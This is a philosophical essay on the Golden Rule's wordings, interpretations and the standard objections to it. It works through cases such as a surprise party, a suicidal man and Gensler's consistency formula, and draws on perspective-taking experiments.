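# The Golden Rule as a Standard for Ethical Behaviour: Objections and Replies

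## What the Golden Rule says and what a workable standard must do

The Golden Rule is the principle that people should treat others as they would want others to treat them. Versions of it appear in Confucian, Hindu, Jewish, Christian and many other texts, and parents and teachers use it to explain to children why some conduct is wrong. Some philosophers treat it as a summary of all morality, while others hold that it gives wrong answers, or none, in difficult cases.

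The Golden Rule is easy to apply when, for example, a driver backing out of a parking space scrapes the door of another car and nobody sees. She thinks about what she would want if she found her own door scraped, concludes that she would want a note with a name and telephone number, and leaves one. Imagining herself on the receiving end of her own act is known as role reversal.

Sometimes circumstances reverse people's roles. Jeffrey Wattles, whose *Quotes from The Golden Rule* collects passages from a 1995 book on the rule, did all the family's kitchen work for two weeks while his wife concentrated on her studies. One day their eight-year-old son handed over his dishes with a faint air of giving a chore to the person whose job it was. Wattles realised that he had treated his wife the same way.

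In both stories, a person's own wishes are the measure of how to treat someone else. Alan Tapper, in *What Is Wrong with the Golden Rule?*, takes this to be what distinguishes the rule from maxims such as "do no harm" or "maximize happiness", which make no reference to what the agent would like. It is also the source of much of the trouble with the rule. Wattles suggests that if Plato had discussed the rule in general form, he would have objected with a line from the *Republic*: "Nothing imperfect is the measure of anything." People's wants are imperfect, so a rule that measures conduct by them may be imperfect too.

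### The wordings

Marcus Singer (1967), in the encyclopedia entry *Golden Rule*, thinks that Confucius was probably the first to formulate the rule, around 500 BCE: "What you do not like when done to yourself do not do to others." Hillel, a Jewish teacher of the first century BCE and the first century CE, gave a very similar answer to a man who wanted the whole of Jewish law explained while he stood on one foot: "What is hateful to you, do not do unto your fellow man." In Luke 6:31 Jesus teaches, "Do to others as you would have them do to you." Matthew 7:12 has nearly the same sentence and adds that this is the law and the prophets. The Mahabharata, the Sanskrit epic, has a verse that joins the two patterns. It forbids doing to others what you do not wish for yourself, tells you to wish for others what you long for yourself, and calls this the whole of dharma, or duty. (Whether such wide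 agreement counts as evidence for the rule is a separate question, which comes up with the 1993 Declaration Toward a Global Ethic.)

Confucius and Hillel used the negative form, sometimes called the Silver Rule: do not treat others as you would not want them to treat you. The Gospels have the positive form: treat others as you would want them to treat you. Many readers have seen a large moral difference between the two, usually holding that the positive form calls for active kindness and the negative form only for restraint. Andrew Plaks (2005), in an encyclopedia entry on the rule, notes that some writers prefer the negative form because a person who acts on the positive one may impose personal preferences on others. Plaks doubts that the ancient authors were choosing between two moralities. Early Christian texts such as the Didache recast the Gospel saying in negative words, and the Confucian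 philosopher Mencius has a positive version of the rule that the Analects states negatively.

Singer reports an argument that the positive and negative forms are logically equivalent. Wanting others not to lie to you means wanting them to tell you the truth. In general, "A wants x to happen" amounts to "A does not want x not to happen", so anyone can reword a wish that fits one form to fit the other. The argument needs two assumptions, and if both hold, the forms differ only in emphasis. First, "does not want" must mean dislike, as it usually does in conversation, because someone indifferent to x neither wants it nor wants its absence. Second, failing to act must count as a way of treating someone. If you would hate to be left lying injured in a ditch, the negative form obliges you to stop for an injured stranger only if driving past is something you do to him.

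The negative form may still be easier to use. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Golden Rule* points out that any society broadly agrees on what counts as harm and mistreatment, so people already expect one another to avoid them. The positive form also requires a person to work out which benefits to provide, to whom, and where to stop.

The command to "love your neighbour as yourself", from Leviticus 19:18, has long been associated with the Golden Rule. Menahem Kister (2022), in *The Golden Rule and Ancient Jewish Biblical Exegesis*, argues that rabbinic sayings, Gospel passages, parts of Paul's letters and the Didache all preserve variants of one Jewish tradition, in which a teacher cites either the Golden Rule or the verse from Leviticus as the summary of the Torah. Some ancient teachers therefore treated the two as interchangeable, but they demand different things. Loving a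 neighbour as oneself means identifying with the neighbour's good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that nobody can love on request, whereas almost anyone can consider how they would like to be treated and act accordingly. The driver in the car park, for example, could leave her note even for someone she detested. Turning the other cheek and loving one's enemies demand still more, and some complaints that the Golden Rule is too saintly for ordinary life are really complaints about these other commands.

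### Why it is not repayment in kind

Children often think the Golden Rule is about getting even. *The Moral Advantage*, in its chapter *Empathic Morality and the Golden Rule*, suggests explaining the rule to a group of five-year-olds in a couple of different wordings, checking that they understand the words, and then asking them to repeat it. Most say something like "Do back to other people what they do to you." MoralEdK12, a website on moral education, describes the same misreading at the second stage of a well-known scheme of moral development, when children think of fairness as an exchange of favours and take the rule to mean that they should hit whoever hits them.

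The five-year-olds have replaced what you would want someone to do, which is what the Golden Rule refers to, with what someone did to you, which is the basis of repayment in kind. Rashi, the medieval commentator, illustrated the ban on revenge in Leviticus with a man who refuses to lend his neighbour an axe and the next day asks to borrow the neighbour's. If the neighbour refuses because the first man refused, that is revenge. Under the Golden Rule, the neighbour has only to consider whether he would want the loan if he were the one who needed an axe, regardless of the earlier refusal.

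Scholars sometimes call the Golden Rule an "ethic of reciprocity", which obscures the fact that it still applies when others break it. In a reciprocal arrangement, Tapper writes, each side gives and gains, and if one defaults the other is released. Confucius seems to have seen that the rule does not settle how to respond to wrongdoing, since in another passage of the Analects he advises repaying good conduct in kind and meeting injury with justice.

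### Three readings

The short ancient statements of the rule leave open what must match between how you act and how you want others to act. Suppose an experienced novelist wants readers of her drafts to mark every weak sentence and skip the compliments. A beginner gives her the first story he has finished and would like to know what she thinks.

On the literal reading, you should do to others the same acts you want done to you. The novelist wants blunt criticism, so she should mark every weak sentence in the beginner's story and skip the compliments.

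The general reading comes from Singer, who distinguishes the particular things a person wants from the general way that person wants others to behave. On this reading, the rule is to treat others by the same general standards you want them to use with you. The novelist wants blunt criticism in particular, but in general she wants her critics to take account of her wishes and needs. To apply that standard to the beginner, she has to find out what he hopes to learn and how much criticism he can use.

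The same-situation reading works through role reversal. It says that you may treat another person only in ways you now accept being treated if you were in exactly that person's situation, with their relevant traits. The novelist imagines having the beginner's inexperience, shaky confidence and hopes for the story, and asks whether she accepts a critic going through her pages in that way. If she does not, she may not do it to him. The test depends on her present attitude towards the imagined case, which may differ from how she would feel in it. She can accept being told, as a beginner, that the plot does not work, even though she knows that the beginner would rather not hear it.

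In the car park example, all three readings lead to leaving the note, which is why people can use the rule for years without noticing that there is more than one reading. The readings can give different answers when the two parties differ. The philosopher Harry Gensler, a leading defender of the rule, concedes in *GR Logic* that loose wordings invite objections and that the literal version ignores differences between people and their circumstances. The other two readings address these differences but require more knowledge. On the general reading, a person has to know which standards to apply, and the rule does not list them. On the same-situation reading, a person has to know a good deal about someone else's life and be able to imagine living it.

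### Procedure, criterion or consistency check

Even if a critic shows that the Golden Rule gives a bad result, the rule may still be useful, depending on what it was supposed to do.

The Golden Rule might be a decision procedure, a method for finding out what to do, which is how the driver used it. It might instead be a criterion of rightness, a statement of what makes acts right, whether or not anyone can use it when deciding. A standard can be one without being the other. For example, someone may believe that the right act is always the one that produces the most happiness, but that people who try to calculate happiness before every act will do badly at it. Similarly, the Golden Rule could be a good method for finding right acts without explaining why they are right. One might think the driver ought to leave a note because she has damaged another person's property, and that her own wishes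 about notes only helped her see this.

Gensler gives the rule a narrower role, as a precise test of consistency that must be combined with other things, such as knowledge, before it leads reliably to right action. The test checks whether two attitudes fit together. Suppose the driver wants to drive off without leaving a note but is unwilling that anyone should do this to her in the same situation. The test rules out this combination but does not determine which attitude she must give up. She can pass by leaving the note or by deciding that she would not mind if a stranger who scraped her door drove away without leaving one.

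The rule's defenders and critics disagree mainly about how much is lost by this retreat. Tapper holds the rule to the highest standard, that all morally good actions can be deduced from it, and finds that it fails. Tapper also challenges Singer on the general reading, arguing that if the rule means the same standards apply to everyone, then people must already have the standards, "but having brought in these standards what need is there for the rule?" Archbishop Richard Whately had similarly argued in the nineteenth century that the rule presupposes notions of justice and cannot teach them. Singer replies that the rule helps to fix the standards and need not do everything. This is a reasonable reply, because a person can know perfectly well that driving off is wrong and still make a private exception, which the rule forbids. But it gives up the claim that the rule is the whole of morality.

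The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the rule as a rule of thumb for small groups, where people share customs and can see when someone takes more than they give. It argues that many of the faults philosophers find come from turning a guide for families and neighbours into a universal principle. *Which golden rule of ethics?* sorts modern interpretations into "material", "relativistic" and "formal" versions. It judges the formal version virtually irrefutable and the material one less evident, though not necessarily false. A version that commits itself to very little is hard to refute, so irrefutability has to be weighed against usefulness.

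### Four tests

For the rule to serve as a standard for deciding what to do, it has to meet four conditions.

A workable standard must reduce a person's uncertainty about how to act, and it must not give two people opposite answers to the same question. These requirements are harder for the Golden Rule to meet when an act affects third parties, people other than the agent and the direct recipient, because the ancient wordings do not specify whose place the agent should imagine occupying.

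The answer must also be acceptable. Tapper imagines that I owe you $100. If you owed me the money, I would happily let it go, so I conclude that I need not pay you. This answer is definite but wrong, because my generosity about money has no bearing on what I owe you. Tapper adds that Gensler cannot dismiss the case by excluding flawed desires, because a generous desire is not flawed. The case is most damaging to the literal reading. On the general reading, I want others to respect my wishes about money they owe me, so I must respect your wish to be paid.

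Deciding which answers are acceptable requires some prior moral judgment, and a defender of the rule may fairly ask where that judgment comes from. Tapper relies on what he calls common sense morality and admits that if he has misdescribed it, he may also be wrong about the rule. The test is fairest when it uses judgments that nearly everyone shares, such as that people should pay their debts.

An ordinary person must be able to apply a workable standard. Thomas Hobbes thought this was the Golden Rule's great strength and called the rule "intelligible even to the meanest capacity". The five-year-olds suggest some caution, and so does a training programme that Wattles describes. Studies had shown that many people, even in the helping professions, fail to show empathy in a way that helps the client. In response, Jean Hughes, Joyce Carver and Ruth MacKay, professors of nursing at Dalhousie University,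 gave nurses in a hospital burn unit 20 to 25 hours of lectures, role-play and review of videotaped exercises. The nurses' behaviour improved consistently and had not declined after seven months. Above all, they learned to check their impressions with the patient, because small wrong assumptions added up to serious misunderstandings. "Imagination is not enough," Wattles concludes. If nurses need practice to grasp what a patient is going through, the same-situation reading is harder to apply than it looks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people can follow the rule with little empathy, by keeping to the conventions of fair dealing that their community already accepts. That makes the rule easier to apply, but it also makes the rule depend on those conventions being good.

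Finally, a workable standard must cover all the areas of life in which people have duties. A rule that gives sound, simple advice about scraped cars might give none about some of these areas.

### Kant's footnote

The best-known attack on the rule is a single footnote in Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Kant's supreme principle of morality, the categorical imperative, is to act only on maxims that you can will as universal law. The footnote, on page 4:430 of the standard edition, comes just after he restates this principle as a command to treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means, and applies it to a man who makes a lying promise. Kant warns readers not to think that the Golden Rule would deal with the liar just as well. He quotes the opening words of its negative form in Latin, *quod tibi non vis fieri*, calls it trivial, and denies that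 it could serve "as a standard or principle". He says it only follows from his own principle, and with various limitations.

Kant argues that the Golden Rule cannot be a universal law, for three reasons. It contains no ground for duties to oneself. It contains no ground for duties of love towards others, since many people would gladly agree to go without help if that excused them from helping. And it contains no ground for the duties people strictly owe one another, because a criminal could use it to argue against the judge who punishes him.

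The first two complaints are that the rule fails to cover some duties. The third is that it gives an unacceptable answer, which is the complaint most likely to worry someone who thinks of it as a rule of justice. Kant names only the negative form, but his remark about people who would forgo help also counts against the positive form, since that form does not require a person who wants no help to help others. Derek Parfit, who compared the rule with Kant's principle at length in *On What Matters* (2011), concluded that "Kant's contempt for the Golden Rule is not justified".

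## People with different tastes

The driver who scraped a car could assume that its owner wanted roughly what she would want, but people often want different things. In *Maxims for Revolutionists* (1903), George Bernard Shaw advised readers not to do to others as they would have others do to them, because "their tastes may not be the same." He also called loving your neighbour as yourself an impertinence if you are on good terms with yourself and an injury if you are on bad ones.

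The philosopher L. J. Russell made a similar complaint in 1942, recounted in Walker and Walker's *The Golden Rule Revisited* (2018), that under the rule a person would have "only to consult his own tastes and needs" to find out how to behave. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Imagining Yourself in Another's Shoes versus Extending Your Concern*, calls this the Cherry Pie Problem. Suppose you love cherry pie and are planning a party for someone who loathes it and would rather have chocolate cake. If you serve what you would want, you will serve them cherry pie.

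Because an unwanted slice of pie does little damage, critics often replace the pie lover with a masochist, who enjoys pain and wants other people to inflict it. On the literal reading, the masochist ought to hurt people who hate pain. The negative form is only slightly better. It does not require him to hurt anyone, but it does not forbid it either, because he does not object to being hurt.

### The surprise party

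Nadia loves surprise parties and wants to do something for her friend Owen's fortieth birthday. Owen hates being the centre of attention and dreads the idea of a surprise party.

On the literal reading, Nadia should do for Owen what she would like someone to do for her, so she throws him a surprise party with thirty guests. The negative form, read just as literally, doesn't require the party but permits it, since Nadia wouldn't mind one herself. It can also stop people from doing things that others would enjoy. Owen dreads surprise parties, so he decides to spare Nadia one on her birthday and sends a card. Nadia is a little disappointed, whereas Owen was miserable at his party. This gives some support to the writers who prefer the negative form because it leaves less room for imposing one's preferences.

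On the general reading, Nadia looks for the standard behind her particular wish. She wants friends who plan her birthday to think about what she would enjoy. If she applies that standard to Owen, she books a table for four at a quiet restaurant. But her wish can be generalized in more than one way. She could also say that she wants her friends to do something bold without checking with her first, because checking would spoil it. That description does not mention parties either, but if she applies it to Owen, she throws him the party with thirty guests. Defenders of the general reading need a reason to prefer one description to the other.

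On the same-situation reading, Nadia imagines opening Owen's front door with Owen's dread of attention. If she is unwilling for anyone to surprise her there, she must not surprise him. This works if she knows about the dread and takes it seriously. But the test depends on her present attitude to the imagined case, and she might think, "If I were that shy, I'd want my friends to drag me out of it." She would then pass the test and hold the party. Derek Parfit's version of the rule, which Walker and Walker quote, adds that she must "rationally be willing" to receive this treatment if she were in Owen's position and relevantly like him. A critic could then argue that her willingness is not rational, though this might not change her mind.

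The masochist is less of a problem on these two readings. He wants others to respect his wishes about his own body, so on the general reading he must respect other people's wishes about theirs. On the same-situation reading, he must imagine hating pain as much as his victim does, and he would probably not want to be hurt if he felt that way. A masochist who sincerely accepted being hurt even then would be more like the fanatic, who needs separate treatment.

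### Wanting one's own tastes considered

The philosopher Walter Stace replied in 1937 that Shaw had overlooked people's wish to have their own tastes taken into account. Nadia wants a surprise party, but she also wants her friends to consider her tastes. The Golden Rule applies to this second wish too, because it is about how others treat her. She must therefore consider Owen's tastes, which rule out the party. Stace concluded that the rule could express the core of a universal morality even if no two people had any tastes or needs in common.

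Stace's reply leaves Nadia with two conflicting wishes. If she acts on her wish for a party, she gives Owen one, but if she acts on her wish for consideration, she does not. The reply therefore needs a reason to put the wish for consideration first.

Marcus Singer's distinction between particular and general wishes, set out in a 1963 article, can help answer Shaw's objection. The objection works against the literal reading of the Golden Rule, which copies particular wishes, but it gives no reason to reject the general reading, which sets them aside. It even relies on something like the general reading, since Shaw assumes that a person's tastes ought to affect how others treat them.

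A rule for people with different tastes is better based on wishes that would survive a change of taste, which is one reason to give the general wish priority. If Nadia stopped enjoying surprise parties, she would no longer want one, but she would still want her friends to think about what she enjoys. The same test helps to choose between the two general descriptions of her wish. Her desire for bold gestures without any checking would disappear along with her love of surprises, so it is another particular taste.

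The general reading, however, gives less definite guidance. Nadia has to take Owen's tastes into account, but she does not have to do whatever he would like, so she must still decide how much weight to give them. Walker and Walker describe a doctor who has to explain a grave prognosis. The doctor would want the whole truth, and so might a patient with the strength and family support to prepare for death. Another patient may have neither. The general reading requires the doctor to consider this difference, but it does not settle how much to tell the second patient.

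### Whether the rule corrects itself

Jeffrey Wattles argues that we can use the Golden Rule to correct its misuse. Many of its embarrassing results come from applying it crudely, for instance by ignoring differences in taste. But applying the rule to someone is a way of treating that person, so the rule covers that too. Nadia can ask whether she would want Owen to plan her birthday by consulting only his tastes. She would not, because she would get only a card, so she should not plan his birthday by consulting only hers. Jouni Reinikainen developed this argument in more detail in 2005.

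This repair may look circular because it relies on Nadia's wishes again, when the original complaint was that her wishes are a poor guide to how she should treat Owen. If she cannot rely on what she wants for her birthday, it is unclear why she should rely on how she wants others to apply the rule.

The argument assumes only that Nadia wants others to consider her tastes, which anyone can check by asking her. It would be circular if it assumed instead that people ought to consider one another's tastes. Self-correction works because nearly everyone shares Nadia's wish, while their tastes in things like parties vary much more.

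Applying the Golden Rule to one's method of choosing for others does not always protect their different tastes. Suppose a man loves having his friends order for him in restaurants without asking, because they choose dishes he would never have tried. He would be happy for others to ignore his preferences about food, so he orders for everyone at the table. But he would be annoyed if a friend insisted that he choose his own dinner, because he wants people to respect his liking for surprises. By the same standard, he has to respect other people's liking for choosing their own food. This argument would fail only for someone who did not care whether others heeded any of his wishes.

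Self-correction can also help identify which differences between people matter. Most people want others to take account of their taste in food but do not want prejudice about their race or nationality to affect how others treat them. If they apply the same standard to others, they will take account of other people's tastes and disregard their own prejudices.

The argument does make the rule harder to use, which is a drawback for anyone who values it for being easy. A hurried host or a six-year-old may apply the rule once, get the wrong answer and stop. The correction helps only those who think to ask whether they would accept others applying the rule in the same way.

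### The Platinum Rule

If applying the corrected rule requires Nadia to find out what Owen wants, she might as well use the Platinum Rule, which is to treat others as they want to be treated. Singer discussed the same principle in 1963 as the "inversion" of the Golden Rule. It gives the right answer about Owen's birthday, and it forbids the masochist from hurting people who don't want to be hurt.

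Schwitzgebel argues that imagining what you would want in another person's place adds needless difficulty. To choose a dessert for a guest, you have to imagine having the guest's preferences and then work out what you would want, which is more complicated than serving the dessert the guest prefers. You also have to decide which of your own beliefs, desires and personality traits to change and which to keep. In extreme cases there may be no right answer. Schwitzgebel asks what treat you would want if you were a prize-winning show poodle, and suggests that it is better to find out what such dogs tend to like.

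*The Habit of Imagining*, on Religion Online, amends the rule to say that you should treat every individual as you imagine you would want others to treat you if you really were that individual. The article admits that people's desires conflict and that some people want what is bad for them, but considers the amended rule more workable than the original because it acknowledges that people differ.

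The Platinum Rule also has problems. Walker and Walker point out that, taken at face value, it requires you to hand over your property, or even become someone's slave, if that is what the other person would like. If Owen would like Nadia's car for his birthday, she has to give it to him. Kant thought that a maxim of sacrificing one's own happiness and true wants for the sake of others would contradict itself as a universal law. For example, if Nadia wanted only whatever Owen wanted, and Owen wanted only whatever Nadia wanted, neither would have a wish for the other to satisfy.

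Nadia may also not know what another person wants. With strangers, she would have to guess, and she might rely on stereotypes. Walker and Walker think this problem is growing, because travel and migration bring together people whose values may be "mutually unknown or unknowable". She could ask, but people do not always answer truthfully. Owen might say he would love a party to avoid seeming ungrateful, and someone else might exaggerate a need for personal gain. Even an honest answer can be misinformed if the person does not understand the choice. A person may also want something that would harm him, which is an especially serious problem when he is suicidal.

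Asking people what they want sometimes defeats the purpose. Walker and Walker borrow a case from the political philosopher Michael Sandel, in which an elderly mother wants to know how her son is, and you, her other child, know that he has died in an accident. You cannot ask whether she would want to know about a death in the family without telling her most of it. On the literal reading of the Golden Rule, whether you should tell her depends on whether you would want the truth yourself, and people differ about that. On the Platinum Rule, it depends on what she would want, which you have to work out from what you know of her.

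The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends including people in decisions that affect them, with questions such as "Is it OK with you if…". Where you cannot ask, it suggests that a prediction based on what the person has liked in the past, or on what a friend of theirs can tell you, is better than putting yourself in their place. It also warns that imagining someone else's point of view on your own is often paternalistic, since you choose what is best for them and nobody checks your conclusion.

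These difficulties suggest that the Platinum Rule needs limits, and the general reading of the Golden Rule can supply some of them. Nadia wants her friends to take her wishes seriously, but she does not expect them to satisfy every wish however much it burdens them. If she holds herself to the same standard, she will cancel the surprise party and keep her car. She needs to know Owen's wishes to follow the Golden Rule, but they do not replace it. In medicine the two rules may lead to similar decisions. Walker and Walker think the inversion suits decisions about major surgery or the withdrawal of life support, where the patient's autonomy matters a great deal. But most doctors would also want to make these decisions for themselves if they were patients.

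### Whether anyone can imagine being someone else

The philosopher Dan Flores argues that any version of the rule that relies on role reversal demands something impossible. Harry Gensler asks people to imagine themselves "vividly and accurately" in another person's place, and Flores denies that anyone can do this accurately.

The argument uses the film *Being John Malkovich*, in which a man named Craig goes through a door and experiences whatever the actor John Malkovich experiences. If Craig has exactly Malkovich's experiences, including Malkovich's reactions to them, then nothing distinguishes Craig from Malkovich, and only one person is having the experiences. If Craig remains aware of being Craig, his experiences differ from Malkovich's, since Malkovich is not aware of being Craig, and Craig cannot know what Malkovich's are like. Either way, Flores concludes, Craig has not put himself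 in Malkovich's place. If the Golden Rule requires people to do this, nobody can follow it.

The argument sets the standard of accuracy too high. A street map can be accurate without being a street, and Nadia can accurately imagine that Owen would feel trapped and embarrassed without feeling exactly what he would feel. She only needs to get right the facts that bear on whether to hold the party.

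Gensler's version also tests whether Nadia, as herself and with her present attitudes, is willing for someone to surprise her if she were in Owen's situation. If she turned into Owen, the test could no longer check her consistency. This also helps with Schwitzgebel's poodle. A dog owner can find out what the dog likes and ask whether she is now willing for someone to ignore her likings if she were in the dog's position. She doesn't have to discover what she would want as a poodle.

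Flores considers a less demanding interpretation, on which people need only imagine having the traits of the other person that they think are relevant. He replies that they may be wrong about which traits are relevant, so the result may still be inaccurate. That is true, but it applies to any standard that requires factual knowledge. A doctor who tries to avoid harming patients may also be mistaken about what will harm them. The argument also does not apply to the general reading, because Nadia can find out that Owen dislikes parties and respect that without imagining anything.

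The remaining part of Flores's objection is the practical worry that people may often be wrong when they imagine someone else's point of view, and may not notice. Psychologists have tested both possibilities.

### Imagining and asking

Role reversal might make people more willing to treat others well, or give them a better idea of what others want. Batson, Lishner and colleagues tested its effect on moral action in *As you would have them do unto you* (2003). In one experiment, participants assigned themselves and another person to two tasks, one clearly more desirable. Participants who first imagined themselves in the other person's place were hardly more likely to act morally than those who received no such instruction. Imagining the other person's feelings increased both empathy and moral action, according to *Emotion regulation of others' positive and negative emotions*, a later paper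 that summarises this work.

In a second experiment by Batson and colleagues, participants started with an arrangement that favoured them and left the other person with nothing, but they could change it to an equal one. This time, imagining themselves in the other's place made participants more likely to choose the equal arrangement. Role reversal may therefore work better when the other person is plainly worse off than when both start out equal and one must take the dull task.

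Schwitzgebel reports a weaker but related result. He and his collaborators showed each online participant either one of ninety arguments for giving to charity or a control text, then let them donate part of a $10 bonus. Participants who read one of the eight arguments that used perspective-taking or similar thought experiments donated $3.29 on average, compared with $3.43 for those who read the other arguments, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But the researchers were comparing written arguments, and they did not measure how much imagining the readers did.

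Nadia already wants Owen to have a good birthday, so her problem is a lack of knowledge. *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), by Eyal, Steffel and Epley, reports 25 experiments on whether imagining another person's perspective helps people judge what that person thinks or feels. When the researchers described some of the tests to 336 people, about 68 per cent predicted that participants told to imagine the other person's perspective would be more accurate, and 16 per cent predicted that they would be less accurate.

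In the first fifteen experiments, participants judged strangers. They identified emotions from photographs of faces, eyes or postures, told genuine smiles from fake ones, or decided whether people on video were lying. Participants told to take the other person's perspective reported trying harder to do so, but they were slightly less accurate than those given no special instructions. In the next nine, participants mostly predicted the tastes and opinions of a romantic partner or a stranger they had just met, on subjects such as films, jokes, art and leisure activities. Again, taking the other person's perspective did not improve accuracy. Across all 25 experiments, it lowered accuracy by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect that varied between experiments.

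The last experiment compared imagining with asking. It involved 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner in each couple predicted, on a seven-point scale, how strongly the other would agree with twenty statements of opinion. An earlier version of the questionnaire included the statement "I would like to spend a year in London or Paris." The researchers randomly assigned the predictors to different strategies. Some used whatever strategy they liked. Some spent about five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were that partner. Others spent about five minutes asking their partner about either all the statements or half of them. The partners then separated and filled in the questionnaire.

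| Strategy | Average error, in scale points | Exactly right, out of 20 | Confidence, from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any strategy they liked | 1.46 | 4.90 | 7.30 |
| Imagining the partner's day | 1.71 | 3.95 | 7.05 |
| Asking about half the statements (two groups) | 1.15 and 1.21 | 7.43 and 6.35 | 7.00 and 6.65 |
| Asking about all the statements | 0.88 | 8.60 | 7.55 |

Predictors who imagined their partner's day made larger errors on average than those who used any strategy they liked. They also got fewer answers exactly right, although that difference could be due to chance. Those who asked did much better, but only on the statements they had discussed, for which they had already heard the answers. Yet they were not noticeably more confident than those who had imagined. Across all groups, predictors thought on average that they had got about fourteen of the twenty answers exactly right,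 but they had got about six. *Through a looking glass darkly*, a 2019 review by Epley and Eyal, likewise concludes that asking is the most widely effective method and that people seem largely unable to tell when they are using an effective one.

These results are a problem for the same-situation reading, which relies on imagination, but they give some support to the literal reading. In several of the experiments, Eyal and colleagues told some participants to assume that the other person saw things exactly as they did, and this did not make their predictions significantly worse. An earlier study of married couples found that spouses would have been more accurate if they had simply attributed their own preferences to each other, because couples tend to be alike. Shaw is right that other people's tastes may differ from ours, but setting our own tastes aside helps only if we have a better way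 to predict theirs.

The experiments have an important limit as evidence about the Golden Rule, because everyone in them, including those given no special instructions, was already trying to work out what another person thought. The rule is often most useful to people who have not considered anyone else's point of view. Eyal and colleagues acknowledge that taking another's perspective could lead people to use knowledge they already have but would otherwise overlook. Nadia, for example, may have heard Owen complain about a colleague's surprise party and forgotten it in her excitement. Imagining his face as the lights come on may remind her. If she has never heard him mention surprise parties, she would do better to ask his sister.

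## The suicidal person

Nadia, who loved surprise parties, at least wanted something good for herself. The Golden Rule measures conduct by the agent's own wishes, so an agent who no longer wants to live is a harder case. Martin lost his job last year and his marriage this spring, and for some weeks he has wanted to die. His sister Ruth, who enjoys her life, has begun to worry about him.

Critics use cases like this to raise three distinct objections. First, because Martin wants to die, the rule seems to require him to kill other people. Second, because Ruth would not want anyone to stop her if she felt as he does, the rule seems to forbid her to stop him. Third, because the rule concerns only the treatment of others, it seems to give Martin no reason to preserve his own life, which is Kant's complaint that it contains no ground for duties to oneself. The first two objections, if correct,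 would show that the rule is wrong, while the third might show only that it is incomplete.

### Wanting to die and killing others

The objection about killing depends on the literal reading of the rule, and even on that reading, Martin's wish to die is not enough to support the objection. The rule is about what he wants other people to do to him, and he may want his life to end without wanting anyone to kill him. But if he does want someone to kill him, the literal reading implies that he should kill Ruth.

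Gensler (2017), in *Introduction to Logic*, words the rule differently: "Treat others only as you consent to being treated in the same situation." Because of the word "only", the rule commands no particular act. It forbids doing something to another person while being unwilling to have it done to you in the same situation. Leaving aside "in the same situation" for now, there are four combinations of act and attitude, since Martin can kill Ruth or leave her alone, and he can be willing or unwilling for someone to kill him.

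| What Martin does | His attitude to someone killing him | Literal reading | Gensler's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills Ruth | Willing | Allows | Allows |
| Kills Ruth | Unwilling | Allows | Forbids |
| Leaves Ruth alone | Willing | Forbids | Allows |
| Leaves Ruth alone | Unwilling | Allows | Allows |

Taken literally, the Golden Rule requires people to do to others what they want for themselves, so Martin's wish to die would give him a duty to kill. Gensler's formula requires only that people accept for themselves what they do to others. Martin can therefore follow it by leaving Ruth alone, whatever he wants for himself. But the formula also allows the combination in the first row, because Martin is consistent if he kills Ruth and would accept the same for himself.

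The phrase "in the same situation" makes this much less likely. Martin has to imagine being Ruth, with her friends, her plans for the summer and her wish to go on living. He wants to die because of how his own life has gone, and if he had her life, he would probably object to anyone killing him. If so, he cannot kill her without breaking the rule.

The difficulty remains for someone whose attitude does not depend on the situation. Gensler describes a woman named Mona, who hates herself and wants others to hate her. On the literal reading of the rule, she must hate them. Gensler's formula does not require her to hate them, but it does not forbid it either if she accepts being hated in every situation she can imagine. Similarly, someone who thought no life was worth living, and sincerely accepted that anyone might kill him, could kill without inconsistency. Gensler concedes that people can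 do evil things and still pass the test. In Mona's case, the test also has to be combined with "a healthy self-love".

### Where the formula comes from

Gensler derives the formula from two more basic requirements, and the derivation helps to explain why it cannot rule out every killing. Conscientiousness requires people to keep their actions, resolutions and desires in harmony with their moral beliefs. Impartiality requires them to make similar evaluations of similar acts, regardless of who the individuals are. An essay by Gensler in *Ethics* (2004), an anthology by Gensler, Spurgin and Swindal, sets out the argument with the example of stealing a bicycle from someone named Detra:

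1. If you are conscientious, you will not steal her bicycle unless you believe that stealing it is all right.
2. If you are impartial, you will not believe this unless you also believe that it would be all right for someone to steal your bicycle in the same situation.
3. If you are conscientious, you will not believe that unless you are willing for someone to steal your bicycle in the same situation.

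A conscientious and impartial person therefore steals the bicycle only if they are willing to have one stolen from them in the same way. The argument applies equally to any other act.

The second step relies on universalizability, the principle that if an act is all right in one case, it is all right in every case with the same universal properties. A universal property is one that a person can describe without moral terms, proper names or words like "I". "Stealing a neighbour's bicycle" describes such a property, but "stealing Detra's bicycle" does not. Universalizability is a weaker demand than caring about everyone equally. Parents can think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, as long as they accept that other parents owe more to theirs.

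The third step may seem doubtful, since people often think an act is all right without wanting anyone to do it to them. Gensler answers that "unwilling" means something like "objecting". If we play chess, I would rather you did not beat me, but I object only if you cheat, so in this sense I am willing for you to win. Likewise, the test in Martin's case is whether he would object to someone killing him, not whether he wants it.

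Neither conscientiousness nor impartiality includes a ban on killing. If Martin believes killing Ruth would be wrong, conscientiousness already forbids it. If he believes it would be all right, and accepts being killed himself, impartiality gives him no reason to change his mind. This is why Gensler presents the formula as a supplement to ordinary moral norms, not a replacement for them.

Gensler also leaves open why anyone should be consistent. Perhaps consistency is right in itself, or God commands it, or inconsistent people lose self-respect and the goodwill of others. That last reason may not move someone who expects to have no future. Gensler adds that the duty to be consistent holds only insofar as a person is able to be and no disaster would result. Someone in deep despair may be unable to imagine how much Ruth enjoys her life, and so unable to apply the test properly.

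### Stopping someone who wants to die

Martin phones Ruth, tells her he means to end his life that night, and asks her not to interfere. Ruth imagines feeling as he does and realises she would ask the same. If the Golden Rule requires her to treat him as she would want to be treated in his state, she has to leave him alone.

But Ruth's question is the wrong one for Gensler's test, which depends on what she now accepts being done to her if she is ever in despair, not on what she would want then. She may well think, "If I ever feel like that, I hope somebody stops me." If so, she can stop Martin without inconsistency, even though he does not want her to and she would not want it in his place.

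The difference is one of logical scope. Someone who says "I want people to stop me if I am in despair" has that wish now, whereas "If I were in despair, I would want people to stop me" is a claim about what the person would wish then, and it may be false. Gensler recommends the phrase "willing that if" to mark the distinction. In one of his examples, a father considers punishing his two-year-old, Will, who keeps putting his fingers into electrical outlets. In Will's place, the father would know nothing about electricity and would not want the punishment. But he is now willing that someone should have punished him in such a situation, because it would probably have saved his life.

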